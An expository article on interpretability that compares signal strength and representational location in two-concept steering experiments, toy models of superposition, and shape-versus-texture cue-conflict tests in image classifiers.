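# Experiments with two competing concepts in one activation: separating signal strength from representational location

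## What a two-concept experiment can show that a one-concept experiment cannot

Two-concept experiments test how a neural network responds to two conflicting pieces of information. A researcher puts two concepts that call for different outputs into one input, or directly into the network's internal state, and records which one the output follows. These experiments are part of interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network does by measuring and changing what happens inside it. A network may name or act on a concept because that concept had the largest internal signal, or because it was represented somewhere that the rest of the network uses. Two-concept experiments help distinguish these explanations.

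### Activations, concept vectors and steering

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's output. Researchers call this list an activation and treat it as a vector, with a length and a direction in a space that often has several thousand dimensions. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one activation per token at every layer.

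Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the running activation at each token position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by computing something from the vector and writes by adding the result back in. Part of this computation, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score (a logit) for coming next.

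Much of this research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate the usual recipe for finding one with the concept "code safety". They run a set of safe prompts through the model and average the activations at one layer, do the same with a set of malicious prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the concept vector, v. Steering the model means adding a scaled copy of v while the model runs:

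h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream and α is a number the researcher picks. Many papers call the same operation injection. The text of the prompt stays as it was.

### What "strength" and "location" can mean

Papers use "strength" for at least three quantities. The coefficient is α. The norm is the length of the added vector, which is α times the length of v. The projection is how far the whole activation extends along the concept's direction. It includes whatever the activation had in that direction before the intervention, plus a share of any other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

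The same coefficient can add vectors of very different lengths in different papers, which matters when comparing their results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mostly uses a coefficient of 4 on concept vectors with a mean norm of 4,664 (± 982), so the added vector is about 18,700 long on average and varies between concepts. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first scale every vector to length one, so their coefficient of 4 adds a vector of length 4. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) use a coefficient of 4 to add a vector four times the typical length of an activation at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) justifies such relative units by noting that residual streams differ so much in length between layers and models that one fixed coefficient would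 be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps each vector at its natural length in the main experiments, but rescales the vectors to a common length when comparing ways of extracting them.

Even a carefully matched norm is a poor guide to influence. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) split a steering vector into a part along the directions to which the model's answer letters were most sensitive, and a remainder. The first part held 15.4% of the vector's squared norm, so it was about two-fifths as long as the whole vector. Injected alone, it kept 96.3% of the vector's push toward particular answer options.

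"Location" is also ambiguous. It can mean a token position. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model which one. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. Location can also mean a layer. Rubin and colleagues ran a similar test with nine sentences on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which picked out the altered sentence 89.6% of the time after injection at layer 0 but 37.7% at layer 6, with the same relative strength at both. Finally, location can mean a direction within a single activation, or a subspace, which is a set of directions closed under addition and scaling. The sensitive part that Gao and colleagues isolated is a location in this last sense.

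### Why one concept leaves both explanations open

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the one-concept design. Lindsey gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}" for 50 words, recorded the activation just before each answer, and subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for each word. He then told the model that a thought might have been injected, injected one of the vectors, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The production models reported a thought in none of 100 trials without an injection.

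Suppose we inject the bread vector and the model names "bread". The signal may have been large enough to stand out from everything else in the activation. Or later layers may easily pick up a word like "bread" from the layer where we injected it, so that a modest signal was enough. If α is the signal's strength and g is the gain, meaning how much a unit of signal in a given location changes the output, then the output moves by g × α. A single success shows only that this product was large enough.

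Moving the injection to another layer does not separate signal strength from representational location. Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where he injected it, so changing the layer changed both the vector and its later processing. He describes the result as "a statement both about where concepts are represented and how they are processed". His random vectors do show that direction matters as well as length. The model noticed none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed them on 9 of 100 trials. But the comparison does not show how much extra length would make up for a less noticeable direction.

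*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the effects of signal strength and location can be confused. The study steered a model that handles text, audio and images toward joy, adding at each chosen layer a vector 0.12 times as long as the activation there. Injection at layer 27, where a simple classifier could best read emotion from the activations, raised the measured probability of joy in the output by 0.02. Injection at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55, a reported gap of about 26 times. But four injections add more signal than one. Layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. Layer 27 is also the last of the model's 28 layers, so there is almost no computation left to use the injection. The experiment does show that injecting a concept where it is readable can have almost no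 effect, but it is much less clear how much of the 26-fold gap is due to location.

A researcher could still estimate the gain at many locations by sweeping the strength of one concept at each. But without a competing concept, the injected one only has to stand out from the background, and a weak signal in a mediocre location may do that. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a concept vector directly makes words related to the concept more likely, so a model can name the concept correctly without processing the signal any further.

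### Three hypotheses about which concept wins

When two concepts are present, the simplest expectation is that the stronger signal determines the output. In its discussion, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) conjectures something close to this. A model asked about the Space Needle might activate one subspace for its location, Seattle, and another for its function as an observatory. The subspace that the prompt and example activate together is then likely to "become a winner" and determine the answer. *ORBIT* (2026) provides some geometric support, reporting that when researchers add several steering vectors together, the longer ones can dominate the sum, and that which trait dominates changes with depth. However, this describes the activation, and the output may depend on something else.

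A second possibility is that the concept with the larger signal after weighting by gain wins. This is worth taking seriously because gain is very uneven. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) finds that a small number of directions carry most of the downstream gain and the rest have little effect on the output, though it cautions that the low-gain directions may still hold meaningful information. If so, location matters a great deal, but a concept in a low-gain location can always win with a strong enough signal.

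The remaining hypothesis is a gate, in which only signals in a privileged location have an effect, whatever their size. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows how location could matter in this way. For small changes, adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the logits by approximately αJv, where J (the Jacobian) is the matrix of sensitivities of each logit to each coordinate of the activation. Any part of v that J maps to zero has no visible effect on the output. If the output depended only on the first two of three coordinates, adding (1, 2, 0) and adding (1, 2, 50) would have identical effects. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* describes a biological parallel, in which signals build up before an action in "movement-null" dimensions of brain activity without driving the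 movement. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues identify a small component of each concept vector as a candidate for a privileged location. Pushing along this component changed the model's reports far more often than an equally large push along the remainder.

### A worked example

Let an activation contain two concepts:

h = r + a·u_A + b·u_B

Here u_A and u_B are directions of length one, a and b are the signal strengths, and r is everything else. For simplicity the directions do not overlap. Suppose the network's preference for output A over output B is

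g_A·a − g_B·b

so that A wins when the result is positive. Take a = 2 and b = 6, with gains g_A = 1 and g_B = 0.1. The preference is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and A wins with a third of B's signal. B wins only once b exceeds ten times a, which here means 20.

If the gains were equal, the same strengths would give 2 − 6 = −4, and B would win. If g_B were exactly zero, the preference would stay at 2 however large b became. A gate is therefore the limiting case of unequal gain, so the two are hard to distinguish using any single measurement.

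### The crossed design

A single trial in which A wins with a = 2 and b = 6 rules out the idea that the larger signal always wins. It does not show that location was responsible, because the network may respond strongly to A wherever it appears. Testing each concept at every combination of location and strength can separate these explanations. In the table, location P has a gain of 1 and location Q has a gain of 0.1; under the gate hypothesis, only the signal at P affects the outcome.

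| Concept A | Concept B | Larger signal wins | Larger signal wins after gain | Only P counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in P, strength 2 | in Q, strength 6 | B | A (2 against 0.6) | A |
| in P, strength 6 | in Q, strength 2 | A | A (6 against 0.2) | A |
| in Q, strength 2 | in P, strength 6 | B | B (0.2 against 6) | B |
| in Q, strength 6 | in P, strength 2 | A | B (0.6 against 2) | B |

When the stronger concept also has the better location, all three hypotheses predict the same winner, so the trial cannot distinguish between them. The informative trials are those that put the stronger concept in the worse location. Even in those trials, the gain and gate hypotheses always predict the same winner, so repeating them at these two strengths will not separate the two hypotheses.

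To separate these explanations, an experimenter can keep A in P at strength 2, put B in Q, and gradually raise b. If raw size determines the output, it switches from A to B when the ratio b/a passes 1. If gain determines the output, the crossover moves to the ratio of the gains, which is 10 in this example. If a gate determines the output, there is no crossover. Perception researchers interpret shifted crossovers similarly. In the cue-conflict experiment of *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, people compared the sizes of disks by touch while the cues to size disagreed. The models being tested all predicted that the point at which two disks felt equal would shift toward the cue a person relied on most.

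Swapping the locations then separates the effect of the concept from that of the location. If the factor of 10 comes entirely from the locations, putting A in Q and B in P moves the crossover from 10 to 0.1. If it comes entirely from the concepts, the crossover stays at 10. When both contribute, the swap can still separate their effects, provided they multiply. For example, crossovers of 20 before the swap and 0.2 after it would mean that location P has ten times the effect of Q and concept A has twice the effect of B.

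Hahami and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they injected the same vector into two sentences at unequal strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence had the stronger injection. They then swapped the strengths so that any preference for one sentence position would cancel out. At layer 3, with strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. From layer 15 onward it averaged 47%. Swapping the strengths is the right control, but the experiment used only one concept and asked the model to compare two signals, with nothing in the setup to make them compete for the output.

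Two concepts are easiest to swap between token positions, because a researcher can add either vector at either token. Swapping them between layers is harder, since a concept's direction changes with depth and has to be extracted again at each layer. Concepts can't be swapped between directions, because a "bread" signal moved onto the direction for "justice" is no longer a "bread" signal. The closest substitute is to split each concept's vector into a part inside some subspace and a part outside it, then have the inside part of one concept compete with the outside part of the other.

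The sweep also has an upper limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that too much steering degrades a model's output beyond repair, and Lindsey's models became incoherent at high strengths. Normalisation, which rescales the activation before a layer uses it, complicates the sweep further because raising b also shrinks A's share. If no crossover appears, the experiment therefore gives only a lower bound on the ratio of the two gains. For example, if A still wins at the highest usable ratio, say 50, then the gain in P is at least 50 times the gain in Q, and whether to call that a gate is partly a matter of taste.

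Real networks also depart from the straight lines of the example. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes plateaus, where the response to a change stays small until the change passes a threshold that depends on its direction. A sweep that stops below the threshold would look the same as a gate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the probability of most tokens rises with steering strength, peaks and then falls, and they find the same pattern in real language models. B could therefore overtake A at one strength and fall behind again at a higher one. Two strengths chosen for a comparison may lie on either side of the peak, so the whole curve is worth measuring.

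## Two features stored in the same directions: toy models of superposition

Researchers can only estimate a concept's direction and strength in a language model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to observe both directly. Each feature, the toy counterpart of a concept, has a strength given by a number in the input and a direction given by a column of the weight matrix. These networks often store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

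### The model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into an activation h of only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is the bias, a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network writes feature i along W_i, the i-th column of W, and reads it by projecting h onto the same direction. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with a larger weight on more important features.

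Writing out a single output shows how features can compete:

x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is feature i's own signal, and the sum is the interference. Every other active feature adds its strength times its overlap with feature i. The overlap W_i · W_j is zero when the two directions are at right angles. For directions of length one, it is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is −1 when they are opposite.

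### Why sparse features share directions

Without the ReLU, sharing directions never helps. The network does best by storing the m most important features at right angles and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, two features can point in opposite directions without causing error, as long as only one of them is active. The inactive feature gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, zero.

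Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores one and always guesses the average value for the other, its mean squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores them in opposite directions with zero bias, errors occur only when both are active, and the mean squared error is p²/3. Storing both gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, it reduces the error from about 0.031 to 0.003. The ReLU is essential to this result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained in this case, however sparse the features are.

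The arrangement of five features in two dimensions changed as Elhage and colleagues increased the sparsity. When all the features were usually active, the network stored two at right angles and dropped three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, so the ReLU alone does not remove their interference, and the network learns a slightly negative bias so that small positive values also become zero.

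Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in chemistry, the problem of how points that repel each other spread out over a sphere. Larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, formed similar shapes. The fraction of a dimension that each feature took up depended on the shape: 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that such neat shapes are probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

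### What happens when two features are active

Suppose two features have strengths 0.8 and 0.5, all directions have length one and the bias is zero. If the features' directions are at right angles, the outputs are also 0.8 and 0.5, and making one feature stronger would not change the other's output.

If the two features are an opposite pair in one dimension, then W = (1, −1), and strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give the activation h = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The outputs are ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) = 0, so the stronger feature keeps less than half its original strength and the weaker one is lost. Inputs of 0.3 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so no later computation on h could reveal that the weaker feature was present. If the two strengths are equal, h is zero and both outputs are zero.

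Three features at 120 degrees to each other in two dimensions have overlaps of −0.5. With strengths of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the outputs are:

- ReLU(0.8 − 0.25) = 0.55
- ReLU(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.1
- ReLU(−0.4 − 0.25) = 0

This time the weaker feature just survives. It would have disappeared at a strength of 0.4, half that of its competitor.

More generally, if two unit-length directions have overlap c, their readings before the ReLU differ by (1 − c)(x₁ − x₂). Unless the directions are identical, 1 − c is positive, so the larger input always has the larger reading. The geometry determines whether two features compete and how much the loser shrinks, and if they compete, their relative strength determines which one wins.

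Strength can play this role because every feature has the same gain. If the second feature's direction in the opposite pair instead has length w, the activation is x₁ − w·x₂, and the second feature wins only if x₂ is greater than x₁/w. With w = 0.5, it has to be more than twice as strong as the first, which is the shifted crossover that the gain hypothesis predicts.

In the pentagon, a feature that is absent from the input can have the largest output. Take two features that are not neighbours, which overlap by about −0.81, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. The stronger one has an output of 0.395 and the weaker one has an output of 0. The absent feature between them overlaps with each by about 0.31 and has an output of 0.402. An equal negative bias on every feature would not change this order. So if a model receives two concepts and outputs a third, interference is one possible explanation.

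### Why forcing two features together is untypical

Positive overlap between two features can cause false readings even when only one is active, but storing them in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active. Features that rarely occur together can therefore be stored as opposites with little error. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions to represent four features, grouped in two pairs. The networks stored the members of each pair at right angles when they were always active together, and in opposite directions when they were never active together.

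The same pattern appeared with 20 features and ten dimensions. The features formed two sets of ten, and those within a set always occurred together. The network stored the features within each set almost at right angles to each other, so nearly all of the overlap was between features from different sets. When there was too little room for this, the network placed features that occurred together side by side or merged them into a single direction.

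This is a problem for two-concept experiments. If two independent features are each active 10% of the time, both are active in only 1% of training inputs. If they never occur together, training provides no examples of how to handle the combination. An experimenter who activates both can still observe a winner, as in the opposite pair above, but the result is a side effect of how the network saves space and is weak evidence of how it handles conflicts in ordinary data. Features that often occur together would make a more natural test, but the toy network tends to arrange those features so that they don't compete.

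*Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the term "incidental interference" for overlap between features that rarely or never occur together. Such overlap can still matter on deliberately unusual inputs. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but an attacker can combine features in ways that never occur in natural data. In their small synthetic networks, superposition was enough to make such attacks work.

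### Interference in real language models

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of this would generalise to real networks. Later measurements support the idea that features share directions, but they show a more complicated geometry.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the vectors that language models use to score each output token, in four model families ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After rescaling the vectors to length one, they found that the average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, this implies a typical overlap of about 1/64, so a feature of strength 0.8 would change another's reading by only about 0.01. Random directions would have the same average overlap, so this result is evidence of crowding but not of opposite pairs or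 polygons. It also suggests that two random tokens will barely compete through their output vectors, although particular pairs may overlap much more.

Researchers often study the features inside a model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The coefficients are called latents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and found opposite pairs in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. But the pairs were mostly among latents that are active very often, whereas the toy model forms pairs when features are sparse. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 on a measure that is close to 1 when two latents have opposite directions for both reading and writing.

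These pairs look like two ends of a single axis. Most sparse autoencoders do not allow negative latents, so they need two latents to represent a quantity that can take either sign. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this two-latent solution for quantities that are usually nonzero, and notes that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative. An opposite pair in a real model is therefore weak evidence that two unrelated concepts share a direction.

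The claim that overlap is concentrated where it does little harm has better support. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure "effective interference", which multiplies the overlap of two features by how often they are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary increased while effective interference fell from its peak, as the toy model would suggest. However, the training changed the autoencoder, not Pythia, so the result may reflect the autoencoder as much as Pythia. The remaining interference was also not small. In autoencoders with separate reading and writing directions, positive and negative interactions together made up roughly 40–50% of the squared length of the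 reconstructed activations.

Interference can also help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network of the same kind trained on real text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Words that occur together often had positively overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing it. The months of the year formed a circle, as they do in some language models, an arrangement the original toy model did not explain. If language models store related concepts in this way, putting two of them into one activation may strengthen both, and an experimenter could mistake signal contributed by one concept for the other's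 own strength.

Features that never occur together can point in nearly the same direction rather than in opposite ones. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) studies models that represent images and text in a shared space, and reports a group of features that are never active together but have an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If an experiment activated two such features together, they would add up, whereas an opposite pair would cancel.

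Overlap also affects interventions on features. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, trained sparse autoencoders for the middle of Gemma 2 2B and found that feature directions did not move toward right angles with one another unless the training penalised overlap. With the penalty, they could replace the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model still correctly answered 624 to the same arithmetic problem, now about Aquaman. For a simplified model, they also proved an upper limit on the unintended effects of changing a feature. This limit rises with the size of the change and with the average squared overlap between features.

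The toy model is also limited because it reads each feature along the same direction in which it writes it, which real networks don't have to do. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two directions can be almost at right angles, though they have to be closely aligned if both vectors have a length near one. When they differ, the interference of feature j with feature i depends on r_i · w_j, where r_i is the direction that reads i and w_j is the direction that writes j. In Costa and Tolooshams's autoencoders with separate reading and writing directions, features that were often strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping writing directions, but the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction stayed close to zero. The angle between two concept vectors is therefore not enough to predict whether the concepts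 will compete, because it leaves out how later layers read them.

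## Images whose shape and texture point to different objects

In the toy networks, an experimenter could see the strength and direction of every feature. Experimenters can set up a similar competition in image classifiers, which are much larger networks, but they control only the picture. A cue-conflict image might combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, so a network that must give one answer has to rely on either shape or texture.

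### The original experiment

In the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

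The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects were often many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the main comparison classified every source image correctly. The researchers then combined the images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another while keeping its layout. This gave 1,280 images, and they excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

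Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. For both people and networks, the measure was:

shape bias = correct shape decisions / (correct shape decisions + correct texture decisions)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin, its top three predictions were an Indian elephant, a lemur called the indri and a black swan. These three received 99.9% of the probability, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat.

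Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks classify mainly by local texture because of their training data. To show this, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) also traced texture bias mostly to the data in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Networks they trained on images with conflicting shape and texture learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Less aggressive cropping, longer training, and added blur, noise and colour distortion raised the shape bias of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 62.2%.

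### What the ratio hides

Suppose a network gives the shape answer on 20 of 1,000 images and the texture answer on 60. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. A network with 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers also scores 25%, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. The first network's score is based on 8% of the images and does not show what happened on the other 92%.

Real networks can also have nearly the same shape bias but match shape and texture at different rates. Hermann and colleagues compared an AlexNet trained on category labels with one trained to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly. The networks' shape biases were 29.8% and 29.9%. The first matched the shape on 17.5% of images and the texture on 41.2%, while the second matched the shape on 12.6% and the texture on 29.5%.

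A rise in shape bias can also be misleading. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. Nearly all of this difference came from a drop in texture matches, from 48.2% to 29.8%, while shape matches rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%.

The ratio also ignores how much more probable one answer is than the other. A texture answer counts the same whether it is slightly more probable than the shape answer or has nearly all the probability.

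### Problems with the images and the answers

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both argue that the experiment's images do not separate shape from texture cleanly. Style transfer copies colours and fragments of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may partly reflect shape. Kim and colleagues tested this by checking whether networks recognised the same categories well in the conflict images as in outlines or silhouettes. Accuracy on the shape cue was related mainly to accuracy on outlines and hardly at all to accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue was also related to accuracy on the pure shape images, which suggests that the texture cue contained shape information.

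The cues also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues point out that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up local evidence from the whole image, so it receives more evidence for the texture category simply because texture covers more area. Style transfer also has no setting for the balance between the cues. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable.

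Unequal cues also complicate the human result. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both categories in the conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. In many of the original experiment's trials, people may therefore have chosen the shape because it was the only cue they could identify. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape and click on the texture category, and people still showed a substantial shape bias. The researchers took this as evidence that people find shape very hard to ignore, but unrecognisable textures would produce the same result.

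The answer screen may have contributed too. Burgert and colleagues note that the 16 icons were essentially silhouettes, which could lead an unsure person to pick the icon that matches the image's shape. They used written labels in their experiment, but with images without a conflict, so it is still unclear how much the icons mattered.

For networks, the problem is the restricted set of answers. If a network's first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, but the test accepts only cat and dog, the test records "cat" even though the network's answer was "rabbit". Kim and colleagues report that restricting the labels raised accuracy on the conflict images, averaged over many ImageNet networks, from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. An individual network's shape bias may change much less. ResNet-50's was 19% with all labels and 22% with the restricted set.

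### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replace the contest with a test of what happens when a cue is missing. They argue that a network may follow a cue in a conflict because it is more salient, without depending on it in ordinary images. They took 800 ordinary images, 50 from each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
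- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
- To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one randomly chosen version of every image, while the networks processed all versions. The score is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

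| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images had little texture, but only 28% when their local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mostly on local shape. Training also strongly affects how models rank. A modern training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's score on images with broken-up local shapes, bringing it to about the same level as a standard vision transformer. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, matched people most closely. The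 kind of image also matters, as networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs relied more on texture.

However, the suppressions are not equally strong. In the study's checks, a nearly identical texture filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the measured shape. Part of the difference between 0.80 and 0.28 may therefore come from removing more of one cue than of the other. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on unshuffled images with similar grid lines drawn on them, compared with 0.07 on shuffled images. The lines alone therefore lower the score considerably, but they don't explain the whole effect.

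### Presenting each cue alone

Kim and colleagues also compare shape with texture, but show each cue in a separate image. Their dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each category has 300 images. The shape images are white contours on a black background. For the texture images, the researchers cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, a much smaller gap than in the conflict images.

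The new measure uses the network's full ranking of ImageNet labels. Each image's score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct label, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 1/2. The average score over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. Shape preference is still a ratio, but the two sensitivities are reported alongside it.

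The ranking of networks changes considerably. The table shows Kim and colleagues' results for five CNNs with the same basic training. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Network | Shape bias on conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 6% | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23% |
| VGG-16 | 11% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
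| AlexNet | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% |
| InceptionV3 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 57% |

On the conflict images, AlexNet has more than twice the shape bias of VGG-16. On the new test, AlexNet is worse than VGG-16 at recognising shape and also has a lower shape preference. ResNet-50, the standard example of a texture-biased network, is about equally sensitive to shape and texture.

The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes designed to fool it. On the old test, adversarial training increased shape bias more than methods designed to promote shape recognition did. On the new test, it produced no significant change in preference. One network trained with especially large changes of this kind was worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 at using both shape (a sensitivity of 0.43, compared with 0.56) and texture (0.51, compared with 0.57).

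The case for the new test is weaker than the case against the old one. Kim and colleagues validate it mainly by showing that its results match their expectations about which training methods should increase shape preference. Those expectations are plausible, but a network might not respond to the training as expected. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When the researchers added categories without a distinctive shape or texture, even training designed to promote shape recognition had no significant effect on shape preference. They also report that Burgert and colleagues' suppression method does not detect the expected effects of such training, so the two replacements for the old test disagree.

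Suppression measures how much a network's performance drops without a cue, and REFINED-BIAS measures how well the network uses a cue by itself. Both replacements are useful for finding out whether a network can recognise a cue at all, but because neither makes the cues compete, neither can show which of two recognisable cues the network would favour.

### Finding the losing cue inside the network

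All of these tests measure only the output. To find out whether the shape information is still present when the output follows texture, Hermann and colleagues trained probes without changing the network. Probes are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. One probe learned to name the shape category of each conflict image and another the texture category. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

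In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. But this version of AlexNet had a shape bias of only 37.5%, so its classifications matched texture more often than shape, even though shape was easier to decode. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, texture was easier to decode, at 80.9%, but shape accuracy was still 66.2%. In both networks, shape accuracy fell after the convolutional layers, which suggests that some shape information is lost near the output.

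Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of a network's units encode shape and how many encode texture. They compared each unit's responses to pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and to pairs with the same texture but different objects. Similar responses to images with the same shape are evidence that a unit encodes shape. Of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage, they attributed 349 to shape and 692 to texture. These counts are estimated from scores summed over all units, so they do not identify two separate groups of units.

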